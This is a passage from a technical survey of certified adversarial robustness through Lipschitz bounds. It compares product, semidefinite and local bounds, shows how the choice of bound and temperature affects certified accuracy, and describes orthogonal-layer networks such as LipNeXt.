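Accuracy under attack falls much less than ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, De Palma's teacher classifies 36.5% of images correctly when they are unaltered but incorrectly under attack, compared with 18.3% for the student. Most of the accuracy the student loses is therefore accuracy the teacher would lose under attack anyway. The loss still matters in normal use, where most images are unaltered.

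The loss of accuracy on unaltered images also depends on the difficulty of the data. On MNIST, the AD-CERT students are within 0.6 percentage points of their teachers, even at radius 0.3. Their certified accuracy at that radius is 93.98%, compared with the 74.21% that Tjeng and colleagues found for their network.

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, at 40.39%, almost five points above CC-Dist. It is a different kind of network, 1-Lipschitz by construction when both inputs and outputs are measured in ℓ∞. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. But SortNet also loses ordinary accuracy, classifying only 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. At 2/255, it trails CC-Dist by nearly 14 points on unaltered images and by almost eight in certified accuracy.

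## Global and local Lipschitz bounds for the same trained network

SortNet has a Lipschitz constant built into its design. For most other networks, the constant is unknown after training, so a Lipschitz certificate requires computing an upper bound L. Each certified ℓ2 radius is margin / (√2 · L), so a bound half as large doubles every radius for the same network.

### The product bound

If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a layer with weight matrix W, the largest possible stretch is the *spectral norm* ‖W‖, which is the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU units never increase distances. A network with K layers therefore satisfies

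L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This *product bound* takes little computation, but it assumes that every layer stretches its input by the maximum amount at once. Consecutive layers usually stretch different directions the most.

Take a two-layer network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and the output

f(x) = max(0, 3x) − max(0, 2x).

The first layer's weights are 3 and 2, so its norm is √13, or about 3.61. The second layer's weights are 1 and −1, so its norm is √2, or about 1.41. Multiplying the two norms gives a Lipschitz bound of about 5.10. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because f(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two hidden units rise together and the output subtracts one from the other. The product bound is too high because it also covers the case where one unit rises while the other falls.

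Suppose f is the correct class's lead over its only rival. L then limits how fast the lead itself can change, so the certified radius is f(x)/L, without the √2. At x = 1 the lead is 1, and it falls to zero at x = 0, a distance of 1 away. The product bound certifies a radius of only 0.196.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, where one unit outputs y = max(0, 1000x) and the next outputs max(0, −1000y). The final output is always zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million. In deep networks the errors of the layers multiply, and Kuang and colleagues cite overestimates ranging from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

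Part of the product bound's error depends only on how the weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the bound. Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling that minimises the bound on a three-layer MNIST network. In 31 seconds, the search lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94, which enlarges every certified radius by 22%. A more elaborate method, ECLipsE, reached 17.88 in just under five minutes, which makes the radii 50% larger than the original bound does.

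### Semidefinite bounds

ECLipsE is a faster descendant of LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. LipSDP uses the fact that a ReLU unit's output moves in the same direction as its input, and by no more than the input does. If the input changes by Δz and the output by Δy, then

Δy · (Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only the sizes of these changes and ignores their signs. LipSDP gives each unit a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L such that

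L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ sum over all units of λ · Δy · (Δz − Δy)

for all possible values of the changes. For any two real inputs the right-hand side is at least zero, so ‖Δf‖ cannot exceed L‖Δx‖. Finding the best multipliers is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

In the two-layer example, LipSDP gives L = 3, with multipliers 2 and 3. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then (3Δx − Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + Δy₂², which is never negative. The certified radius at x = 1 rises from 0.196 to 0.333.

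LipSDP cannot reach the true constant of 1 because it ignores biases. The function max(0, 3x) − max(0, 2x − 2) has the same weights as the example, but its slope is 3 between x = 0 and x = 1, where only the first unit is on. A bound that holds for every choice of biases must therefore be at least 3.

The matrix in the semidefinite program grows with the number of neurons. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) measured the effect of this growth using random networks with five inputs and 60 neurons per layer.

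| Layers | Product bound | LipSDP bound | LipSDP time | ECLipsE bound | ECLipsE time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.57 | 0.45 | 4 s | 0.54 | 6 s |
| 10 | 109 | 2.45 | 28 s | 3.97 | 16 s |
| 15 | 4,524 | 16.2 | 101 s | 32.0 | 27 s |
| 20 | 2,694 | 1.62 | 211 s | 4.85 | 37 s |
| 25 | 106,596 | 7.95 | 417 s | 34.2 | 44 s |

In Xu and Sivaranjani's measurements, LipSDP's running time closely follows the cube of the number of layers from 10 layers on, although they describe it as exponential in depth. Polynomial-time algorithms also exist for semidefinite programs, the type of problem LipSDP solves. Cubic growth still makes LipSDP too slow for large networks. At 30 layers and more, it exceeded a one-hour limit unless Xu and Sivaranjani split the network into blocks of ten layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds.

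ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces these programs with formulas. It took 0.05 seconds on the 25-layer network, but its bound was 270. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes another successor, EP-LipSDP, which turns the problem into an eigenvalue problem and keeps LipSDP's optimal bound.

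### Bounds that hold only near one input

A *local Lipschitz bound* L(x, ε) limits how fast the outputs can change between inputs inside the ball of radius ε around x. It can be much smaller than a global bound because many ReLU units are stable inside a small ball, meaning their slope is fixed at 0 or 1. The local bound has to allow for the full range of slopes from 0 to 1 only at the unstable units.

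In the two-layer example, both units are on throughout any ball of radius less than 1 around x = 1. The function is f(x) = x there, so the local bound is 1. The biases help with the local bound because they determine where each unit switches on.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it computes a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to that neuron's input. Multiplying this bound by ε gives an upper limit on how far the neuron's input can move from its value at x. The method uses the resulting range to narrow the neuron's possible slopes, then solves a small semidefinite program for that layer.

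Xu and Sivaranjani tested how the local bound changes with the size of the ball, ε. For a random five-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, the product bound was 67.0. The local bound was 12.2 at ε = 5, 1.61 at ε = 0.2 and 0.235 at ε = 0.0016. The last value matches the network's steepness at the centre of the ball, and no valid bound can be lower.

The method has three variants. On a random network with 70 layers of 120 neurons, the most accurate one took 24 minutes on a laptop and gave a bound of 4,764 for a ball of radius 1. An intermediate variant took six minutes and gave 52,767, and the fastest took 3.4 seconds and gave 28 million. The product bound for the same network was 8 × 10¹⁴.

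A global method can give a smaller Lipschitz bound than a local one. ECLipsE-Gen-Local chooses its multipliers one layer at a time, while LipSDP, a global method, optimises them all together. On the 15-layer network in the table, even the most accurate local variant gave a bound of 28.3, compared with 16.2 from LipSDP.

Mixed-integer programming can find the exact local Lipschitz constant, but Luo and colleagues note that it works only for small networks. They also describe CLEVER, which estimates the constant from the network's steepness at sampled points. The sample can miss the steepest point, so the estimate does not certify robustness.

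### How far a local certificate extends

Using a local bound involves a circularity. The bound determines the certified radius, but it holds only inside the ball chosen to compute it. If margin / (√2 · L(x, ε)) comes out larger than ε, the certificate still stops at ε, because the network may be steeper outside the ball. The usable radius is the smaller of the two numbers, and the best certificate comes from trying different values of ε:

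certified radius = max over ε of min( ε, margin / (√2 · L(x, ε)) ).

As the radius ε around an input grows, the local Lipschitz constant rises or stays the same, so the classification margin divided by that constant tends to fall. The best choice of ε is the value at which ε equals this quotient.

The next table shows this for one input to an MNIST network that Xu and Sivaranjani analysed. Its margin is about 0.97.

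| ε | L(x, ε) | margin / (√2 · L) | Usable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.96 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 0.0625 | 55.58 | 0.0124 | 0.0124 |
| 0.0313 | 47.47 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 0.0156 | 34.92 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
| 0.0078 | 14.29 | 0.0481 | 0.0078 |
| 0.0039 | 6.06 | 0.1134 | 0.0039 |

Ignoring the limit on ε would give a radius of 0.1134 in the last row, 29 times the radius of the ball where the bound holds. The largest valid radius in the table is 0.0156. A finer search between 0.0156 and 0.0197 could increase it slightly.

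In the two-layer example, the local bound at x = 1 is 1 for every ε below 1, so the local certificate's usable radius equals ε and can be made arbitrarily close to 1, the distance to the decision boundary.

In an early study of this kind, *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) extended LipSDP to local regions and used bisection to find the best ε. Their MNIST example used a single image and a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, trained with a certified method at ℓ∞ radius 0.05. They converted the ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ by dividing it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels.

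The certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0589 with the local Lipschitz constant of 6.7529 and 0.0277, or 53% smaller, with the global constant of 14.3764. Both constants came from semidefinite programs, so the difference does not include any gain from using a semidefinite program instead of the product bound.

Hashemi and colleagues also found, on random networks with tanh units, that the local Lipschitz constant approaches the global one as the region grows. Tanh is steep near zero and flat elsewhere. In a larger region, more units can reach both their steep and flat parts, so restricting the input rules out fewer slopes.

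### Certified radii for one MNIST network

The MNIST network in the table has three hidden layers of 128 ELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU. Xu and Sivaranjani trained it with a penalty on steep slopes to a test accuracy of at least 98%. They computed local bounds at 20 inputs, with eight values of ε from 1/256 to 1/2. The product bound of 236.4329 gave a mean certified ℓ2 radius of 0.00199. The local bounds gave a mean radius of 0.01223, 6.14 times as large.

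Most of that gain comes from replacing the bound of 236.4 with 59.956, the local bound at ε = 1/2, rather than from restricting the bound to a small ball. The local bound at that ε is the same for all 20 inputs, so it no longer depends on the location and is in effect a global bound. The replacement enlarges every radius 3.9 times, and using smaller balls enlarges the mean radius by a further factor of about 1.6.

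Xu and Sivaranjani report each input's certified radius and the mean radius, but not the share of a test set that is certified. Counting how many of the listed radii reach each perturbation size gives a rough certification curve for each bound.

| ℓ2 radius | Product bound, 236.4 | Local bound at ε = 1/2, 59.96 | Best local bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 15 | 19 |
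| 0.01 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These counts include all stable predictions, correct or not. Xu and Sivaranjani call the inputs test points but also say they sampled them from the "valid input region" of MNIST, so it is unclear whether all are images of digits.

Even the improved radii are very small. A radius of 0.0122 covers a change of about three steps on the 0–255 scale to a single pixel. In a separate test, an attack with radius 0.5, about 40 times as large, succeeded on only 4.25% of the test set. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but for most test images the nearest one is probably much farther away than the certified radius.

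Xu and Sivaranjani also compared this network with one trained without the penalty. The unpenalised network had a higher bound of 78.7 at ε = 1/2, and the attack succeeded on 9.65% of test images. These results fit the idea that a lower bound goes with greater robustness. But Xu and Sivaranjani do not give the unpenalised network's margins, so readers cannot compare the two networks' certified radii.

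### Using local bounds during training

*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler local bound that is fast enough to compute at every training step. The method first uses interval bounds to find neurons whose output is constant throughout the ball. These neurons cannot pass on any change, so the method deletes each one's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows or columns cannot increase a matrix's spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is at most the ordinary product bound.

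Training can make more neurons constant. Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU unit a learned upper limit, so its output is constant when its input is above the limit as well as below zero. They also penalized neurons that still vary.

They compared this with BCP, an earlier training method that combines interval bounds with a global Lipschitz bound. The table gives results at ℓ2 radius 36/255 for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same ReLU architecture.

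| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified with a global bound | Certified with the local bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| with the local bound | 70.7% | 64.8% | 51.0% | 54.3% |

Each row compares bounds on the same network. The local bound adds 0.5 percentage points to certified accuracy for the BCP network and 3.3 points for the network trained to make that bound tight. Training with the local bound also raised accuracy on unaltered images by five points. With MaxMin units, which output the larger and smaller of each pair of values, certified accuracy reached 60.7%.

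The local bound takes more computation because it must be computed separately for each image. Huang and colleagues avoided most of this computation by skipping images that the global bound certified and those that the network misclassified under attack. For the network trained with the local bound, this left 13.8% of the test set to compute it for.

### What a better bound can add after training

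Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of L may not be enough, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the inputs.

Huang and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.5% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 36/255, it had no certificates, and its accuracy under attack was 32.5%. Even a perfect certifier could therefore certify at most 32.5% of the images, well below the 54.3% achieved by training with the local bound.

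Even the exact Lipschitz constant may not certify every robust image, because the network may be steep in only a small part of the ball. A complete verifier avoids this error but takes much more computation.

A tighter Lipschitz estimate helps most when a network already has large margins relative to its true Lipschitz constant. In Hashemi and colleagues' example of such a network, the local bound more than doubled the certified radius. Training can increase the radius far more. One of Huang and colleagues' MNIST networks, trained with the local bound, had 55.8% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.58. That radius is about 130 times the mean certified radius that Xu and Sivaranjani obtained with local bounds on their network, although the architectures and inputs also differ.

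## Training the same model under different Lipschitz bounds

When Chiron and colleagues trained one residual network under different Lipschitz bounds, it certified 62% of CIFAR-10 images with a bound of 4 and less than 1% with a bound of 128. The bound made this difference even though dividing the scores of any network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and certified radii.

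The difference comes from the training loss, which does depend on the scale of the scores.

### Why the scale of the scores matters in training

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. The loss falls as m grows, but it is almost flat once m exceeds about 5.

A Lipschitz bound of L limits the lead m to √2 · L · d for an image at distance d from the decision boundary. With L = 1 and d = 0.5, the lead is at most 0.71 and the loss is at least 0.40, so training can still lower the loss by moving the boundary farther from a correctly classified image. With L = 32, the lead at the same distance can reach 22.6, where the loss is practically zero. Moving the boundary farther away then barely lowers the loss, and images that are misclassified or close to the boundary dominate the loss.

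Suppose training a 1-Lipschitz network on two images can produce either of two sets of weights, A or B. With A, the correct class's score leads by 0.1 on both images. With B, it leads by 1 on the first image and trails by 0.1 on the second. A classifies both images correctly but certifies each only to a radius of 0.07, while B misclassifies the second image but certifies the first to a radius of 0.71. Raising the Lipschitz bound to 32 allows all these score margins to be 32 times as large.

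| Bound | Total loss with A | Total loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 1.29 | 1.06 |
| L = 32 | 0.08 | 3.24 |

Training under the low bound favours B, which has the larger certified radius, while training under the high bound favours A, which is more accurate.

Changing the bound therefore has the same effect as changing the temperature, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. A bound of 32 is equivalent to a bound of 1 with a temperature of 1/32. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) analysed both extremes of temperature for 1-Lipschitz functions. When a high temperature makes the scores very small, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising the average lead, with errors counting as negative leads. The resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time even if the two classes do not overlap. As the temperature falls, minimising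 cross-entropy comes closer to maximising training accuracy.

### One residual network with bounds from 1 to 128

Earlier training losses for Lipschitz networks often include a temperature τ and an offset ξ. They subtract ξ from the correct class's score, divide all scores by τ, and then compute cross-entropy. Subtracting ξ trains the network to give the correct class a larger lead over the other classes. Chiron and colleagues leave out τ and vary the Lipschitz bound L instead, because dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as dividing L by τ.

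The network is a version of ResNet-18 in which each of 18 layers has a Lipschitz bound of L^(1/18), so the layer bounds multiply to L. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10. The attack uses an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, more than three times the certified radius of 36/255, so certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are not lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy at the same radius.

| Bound L | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified share of correctly classified images | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
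|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 79% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 55% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 36% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 1% | 32.76% |

As the bound tightens, accuracy falls and the certified share of correctly classified images rises. Certified accuracy is the product of the two, so it peaks at an intermediate bound. Of the bounds in the table, 4 gives the highest certified accuracy at this radius.

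Accuracy under attack also peaks at L = 4 but changes much less. With L = 128, almost no images have a certificate at 36/255, yet about a third are still classified correctly under attack at 0.5. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but the global bound probably also greatly underestimates the network's robustness.

Adversarial training without a Lipschitz constraint gave 86.99% accuracy on unaltered images and 61.88% under the same attack. Its accuracy under attack was higher than at any Lipschitz bound in the table, but it gives no useful certificates.

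### How the bound changes the certification curve

Chiron and colleagues report certified accuracy at only one radius. Béthune and colleagues measured it at three radii, on a smaller 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Their τ *multiplies* the scores, so a larger τ acts like a larger Lipschitz bound.

| Score multiplier τ | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
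|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The curves cross, so the best multiplier falls as the radius grows, from 8 at radius zero to 2 at 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. Lowering the multiplier makes the curve start lower and fall more slowly, so the benefit is greatest at large radii. Going from 8 to 1 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points and raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by 27 points. Going from 1 to 0.25 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by another 10 points and raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by only half a point.

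Certified accuracy also gets closer to accuracy under attack as the multiplier decreases. At a radius of 108/255, a multiplier of 8 gives 38.8% accuracy under attack and 2.0% certified accuracy. With a multiplier of 0.25, accuracy under attack is 35.1%, about five points above certified accuracy.

Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, found a similar crossing on TinyImageNet. They report an effective Lipschitz bound that includes any scaling inside the loss. One setting of their method had an effective bound of 10.6, and another had a bound of 4.4 and a larger target margin. The setting with the lower bound was less accurate on unaltered images (33.5% compared with 39.8%). The two had almost the same certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, but the setting with the lower bound had higher certified accuracy at 108/255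 (13.8% compared with 10.7%). These are averages over nine training runs.

### Choosing the bound by calibration

No single bound is best at every radius, so a developer needs a way to choose one. LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) does this using *calibration*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

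A low bound makes a network under-confident, because its scores cannot differ enough to give high probabilities. With L = 1, Chiron and colleagues' network is right 63% of the time, but its average confidence is about 40%. With L = 128, it is over-confident by 5.5 points.

LiST adjusts the bound during training:

1. Set aside 10% of the training images, and start with L = 1.
2. Train for one epoch (one pass through the remaining training images) under the current bound.
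3. Find the temperature T that, when it divides the scores, gives the lowest cross-entropy on the images set aside. T is above 1 if the network is over-confident and below 1 if it is under-confident.
4. Replace L with L/T and return to step 2.
5. Stop when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs. Then fix L and train for another 100 epochs on all the images.

On CIFAR-10, training took about 2,200 epochs and ended with a Lipschitz bound of L ≈ 34.7. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final bounds within 3% of each other.

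Computing T once on a finished 1-Lipschitz network would give a different value, because the best correction for that network is to multiply its scores by about 1.85. Chiron and colleagues explain that the 1-Lipschitz network is much less accurate, so it is calibrated at a lower confidence. Unlike rescaling a finished network, training under a higher bound also changes which images the network classifies correctly.

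| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% | 13.46 points |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% | 1.60 points |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.59% | 34.52% | 43.29% | 0.79 points |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93% | 63.06% | 53.04% | 1.17 points |

Without an offset, LiST gives well-calibrated predictions but certifies far fewer images than a fixed bound of 4. The calibration criterion does not include a perturbation radius, although Chiron and colleagues call the calibrated bound a principled balance between accuracy and robustness. Someone who needs certificates at 36/255 would do better with a lower bound or an offset.

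An offset of 3 raises certified accuracy by almost 29 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 10 points, while calibration remains good. Its main advantage over the fixed bound of 4 is better calibration. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off when offset and temperature increase together, with larger values reducing ordinary accuracy and raising certified accuracy at large radii.

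It is uncertain whether LiST without an offset does better than a fixed bound of 32. The 34.52% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.76 points, but Chiron and colleagues separately report only 25.78% for a network with L = 34.66 and do not explain the difference.

The calibrated bound also depends on the amount of training data. With 10,000 images instead of 50,000, the bound fell from 34.7 to 15.7, and certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%. The network trained on all 50,000 images with a fixed bound of 16 certified 47.2%, about 10 points more than the 10,000-image network at nearly the same bound, so the rise does not show that less data helps.

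### Whether a bound of 1 limits the network

Chiron and colleagues argue that fixing L = 1 often "hinders the network's expressivity" and prevents the large margins needed for certification. If this is read as a claim about what a 1-Lipschitz network can represent, the scaling argument contradicts it.

Béthune and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz functions can produce essentially any decision boundary between two classes. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit 99.96% of CIFAR-100 images with random labels. With a suitably tuned loss, one of their small 1-Lipschitz networks reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as Chiron and colleagues' network with L = 128. The 63% accuracy in the experiment with L = 1 therefore results from combining that bound with a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature would relax the trade-off without changing the bound.

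Other training settings may need to change too. Béthune and colleagues halve the learning rate when they double the score multiplier, because the multiplier also enlarges the gradients.

Temperature has this effect only if something keeps the Lipschitz bound fixed. Losch and colleagues varied the temperature in GloRo, an earlier training loss that lets the bound change. This did not change the effective bound and had little or no effect on accuracy, because training rescaled the scores to compensate. Their own loss divides each difference between scores by its current Lipschitz bound, then applies a fixed scale.

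The size of the network's own bound is then a very poor guide to its accuracy or certified robustness. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks, with different architectures, have bounds of 709.3 and 72.1. After the scaling in the loss, both have an effective bound of 11.6. Both classify 77.6% of unaltered images correctly, and they certify 61.3% and 61.4% of images at a radius of 36/255.

### A constraint on how perturbations grow along a sequence

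In a model that reads text, a perturbation can grow with each additional word. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, tested a constraint that limits this growth. The certified model is a small classifier for toxic comments. It represents each word by an *embedding*, a list of 32 numbers, and reads up to 64 words in order while updating a *state* of eight numbers:

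xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ.

Here uₜ is the embedding of word t, xₜ is the model's state after that word, and A and B are learned matrices. After the last word, the model computes a score s = C x + D u and labels the comment toxic if s is positive.

An attacker may change every number in every embedding by up to δ. Interval bounds track how far each number in the state can move. Let rₜ be the largest such distance after word t. Then

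rₜ ≤ ‖A‖∞ · rₜ₋₁ + δ · ‖B‖∞,

where ‖A‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. Each step multiplies the existing uncertainty by at most ‖A‖∞ and adds a fixed amount for the new word. If ‖A‖∞ is 0.5, the total can never exceed twice that fixed amount. In general, for any norm below 1, it stays below δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞), however long the text.

Thapliyal adds a penalty of λ · max(0, ‖A‖∞ − 1) to the training loss. The penalty is zero once the norm falls below 1, so it doesn't push the norm much lower. The constrained model had a final norm of 0.999, and the unconstrained model 1.091. Over 64 words, the bound is 62 times the fixed amount for the constrained model and almost 2,900 times for the unconstrained one. A norm of exactly 1 would give 64 times, so the constraint helps here by preventing growth, with hardly any contraction.

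Thapliyal describes a norm of 1 as the exact threshold for certification on long sequences. A norm below 1 is enough to keep uncertainty bounded, but it is not necessary. For example, if the rows of A are (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0.5), the norm is 1.1, but when each word adds an uncertainty of b to both numbers in the state, their total uncertainties level off at 4.4b and 2b.

### Certified shares with norms of 0.999 and 1.091

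The shares below cover only comments that each model classifies correctly.

| δ | Norm 0.999 | Norm 1.091 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% | 18.2 points |
| 0.0002 | 48.6% | 31.0% | 17.6 points |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% | 27.2 points |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% | 25.4 points |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% | 12.7 points |

The constraint helps most at the middle and larger radii. As the radius increases, its relative advantage keeps growing, but the difference in percentage points eventually shrinks because the constrained model also certifies fewer and fewer inputs.

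Because the model is linear, the width of the score's interval is proportional to δ and does not depend on which words the comment contains. A comment has a certificate if its score is farther from zero than half that width. The curve therefore shows how far the scores are from zero, just as the curve of a Lipschitz-bounded image classifier shows the size of its margins. By interpolation, the constrained model certifies 41% at a δ of about 0.00036 and 31% at about 0.0007. These radii are about 3.6 times the radii at which the unconstrained model certifies the same shares. The worst-case totals differ by a factor of more than 40, so they greatly exaggerate the constraint's effect on these models.

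Margins limit what both models can certify. For toxic comments that the constrained model classifies correctly, the average score is about 0.14. At δ = 0.001, the interval's half-width is 0.11 to 0.18 for most comments, so a typical toxic comment is near the limit of what the model can certify.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, partly because results vary between training runs. Thapliyal gives the 59.2% as an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of "0.24" and calls the variation moderate. If 0.24 is a fraction, it means 24 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the models at δ = 0.0001. The size is also uncertain because Thapliyal gives 62.9% and 68% for the constrained model elsewhere.

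The other problem is that the interval method can understate robustness. Thapliyal calls it exact for linear models, but it ignores effects that cancel, like the interval bounds for image networks. For a linear model, there is an exact formula. The score can move by at most

δ · (‖CB + D‖₁ + ‖CAB‖₁ + ‖CA²B‖₁ + …),

with one term per word, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This formula allows for cancellation. Some of the 59% of comments that the unconstrained model leaves uncertified at δ = 0.0001 may therefore be robust.

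### What δ measures and what the constraint costs

A δ of 0.0001 is far smaller than any change of wording. Thapliyal found that it is well below the average distance between the embeddings of a word and the same word with a letter missing. A δ of 0.001 only reaches the closest pairs of synonyms. The certificate also covers small changes to all the embeddings at once, whereas replacing one word changes a single embedding by a large amount. The certificates therefore do not show that the classifier resists typing errors or paraphrases.

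Embeddings also have no fixed scale, unlike pixel values. Doubling every embedding and halving B and D leaves every prediction the same but doubles every certified δ. If the two models learned embeddings of different sizes, the same δ is a relatively larger perturbation for the model with smaller embeddings.

Thapliyal reports that accuracy at radius zero stayed flat or rose slightly as the penalty increased, whereas the tighter bounds on image networks reduced it. The constraint may be too mild to reduce accuracy, since the penalty vanishes once the norm is below 1. The certified shares cannot show a drop in accuracy because they leave out misclassified comments, so both curves start at 100% when δ is zero.

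## 1-Lipschitz networks from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

For a long time, most networks built for Lipschitz certificates had at most 32 million parameters. The best of them in 2021 certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 36/255. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2026, has up to two billion parameters. It certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 41.2% of ImageNet images at the same radius.

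### GloRo and orthogonal layers

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced an influential way to train for Lipschitz certificates, called GloRo, in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). It adds an artificial class meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. Suppose L is 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2. At ε = 0.5 the extra class scores 1.91, so the real class wins and the image is certified. At ε = 0.6 the extra class scores 2.05 and wins. Training counts the extra class as a wrong answer, so the network can lower its loss by enlarging the margin or by reducing L. (GloRo's reference code later turned out to certify some inputs that are not robust.)

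GloRo uses the loss to keep L small. Other methods fix L at 1 by making each weight matrix *orthogonal*, meaning it only rotates or reflects its input and so preserves every distance. This removes the main weakness of the product bound, because no layer stretches any direction more than another. Gradients also keep their size as they pass back through many of these layers.

Ordinary gradient steps would destroy orthogonality, so most methods train an unconstrained matrix V and compute an orthogonal matrix W from it. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

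W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. This matrix reverses every direction that the columns of V span and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), then W sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and keeps (1, −1) as it is. The formula is exact, whereas some earlier layers rely on repeated approximation. Lai and colleagues found that one of these, LOT, was still not orthogonal after 50 iterations from a common random starting point.

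Other layers are 1-Lipschitz without being orthogonal. AOL rescales a weight matrix so that it cannot increase the length of any vector, while SLL and Sandwich layers constrain the linear map and nonlinearity together.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* combined several of these ideas. It started from LiResNet, a residual network that improved little beyond about a dozen convolutional blocks, and added eight orthogonal dense layers with 2,048 neurons each. With extra training images from a generative model, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 reached 78.1%, compared with 70.0% for the previous best LiResNet, which had also used generated images. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, has a similar design but uses their own orthogonal layers.

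### How LipNeXt keeps its weights orthogonal

LipNeXt has no unconstrained matrix V. It starts with an orthogonal matrix X and changes it only in ways that keep it orthogonal:

X ← X · exp(A),

where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient and the learning rate. A is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A, and the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, exp(A) is simply a rotation by a small angle.

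Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow. Since the steps are small, Hu and colleagues usually replace it with the first few terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2. In two dimensions, at the largest step size for which they use these three terms, the approximation stretches distances by about two parts in ten million. Over 100,000 such steps, the error could add up to 2%. At the end of each epoch, the optimiser therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

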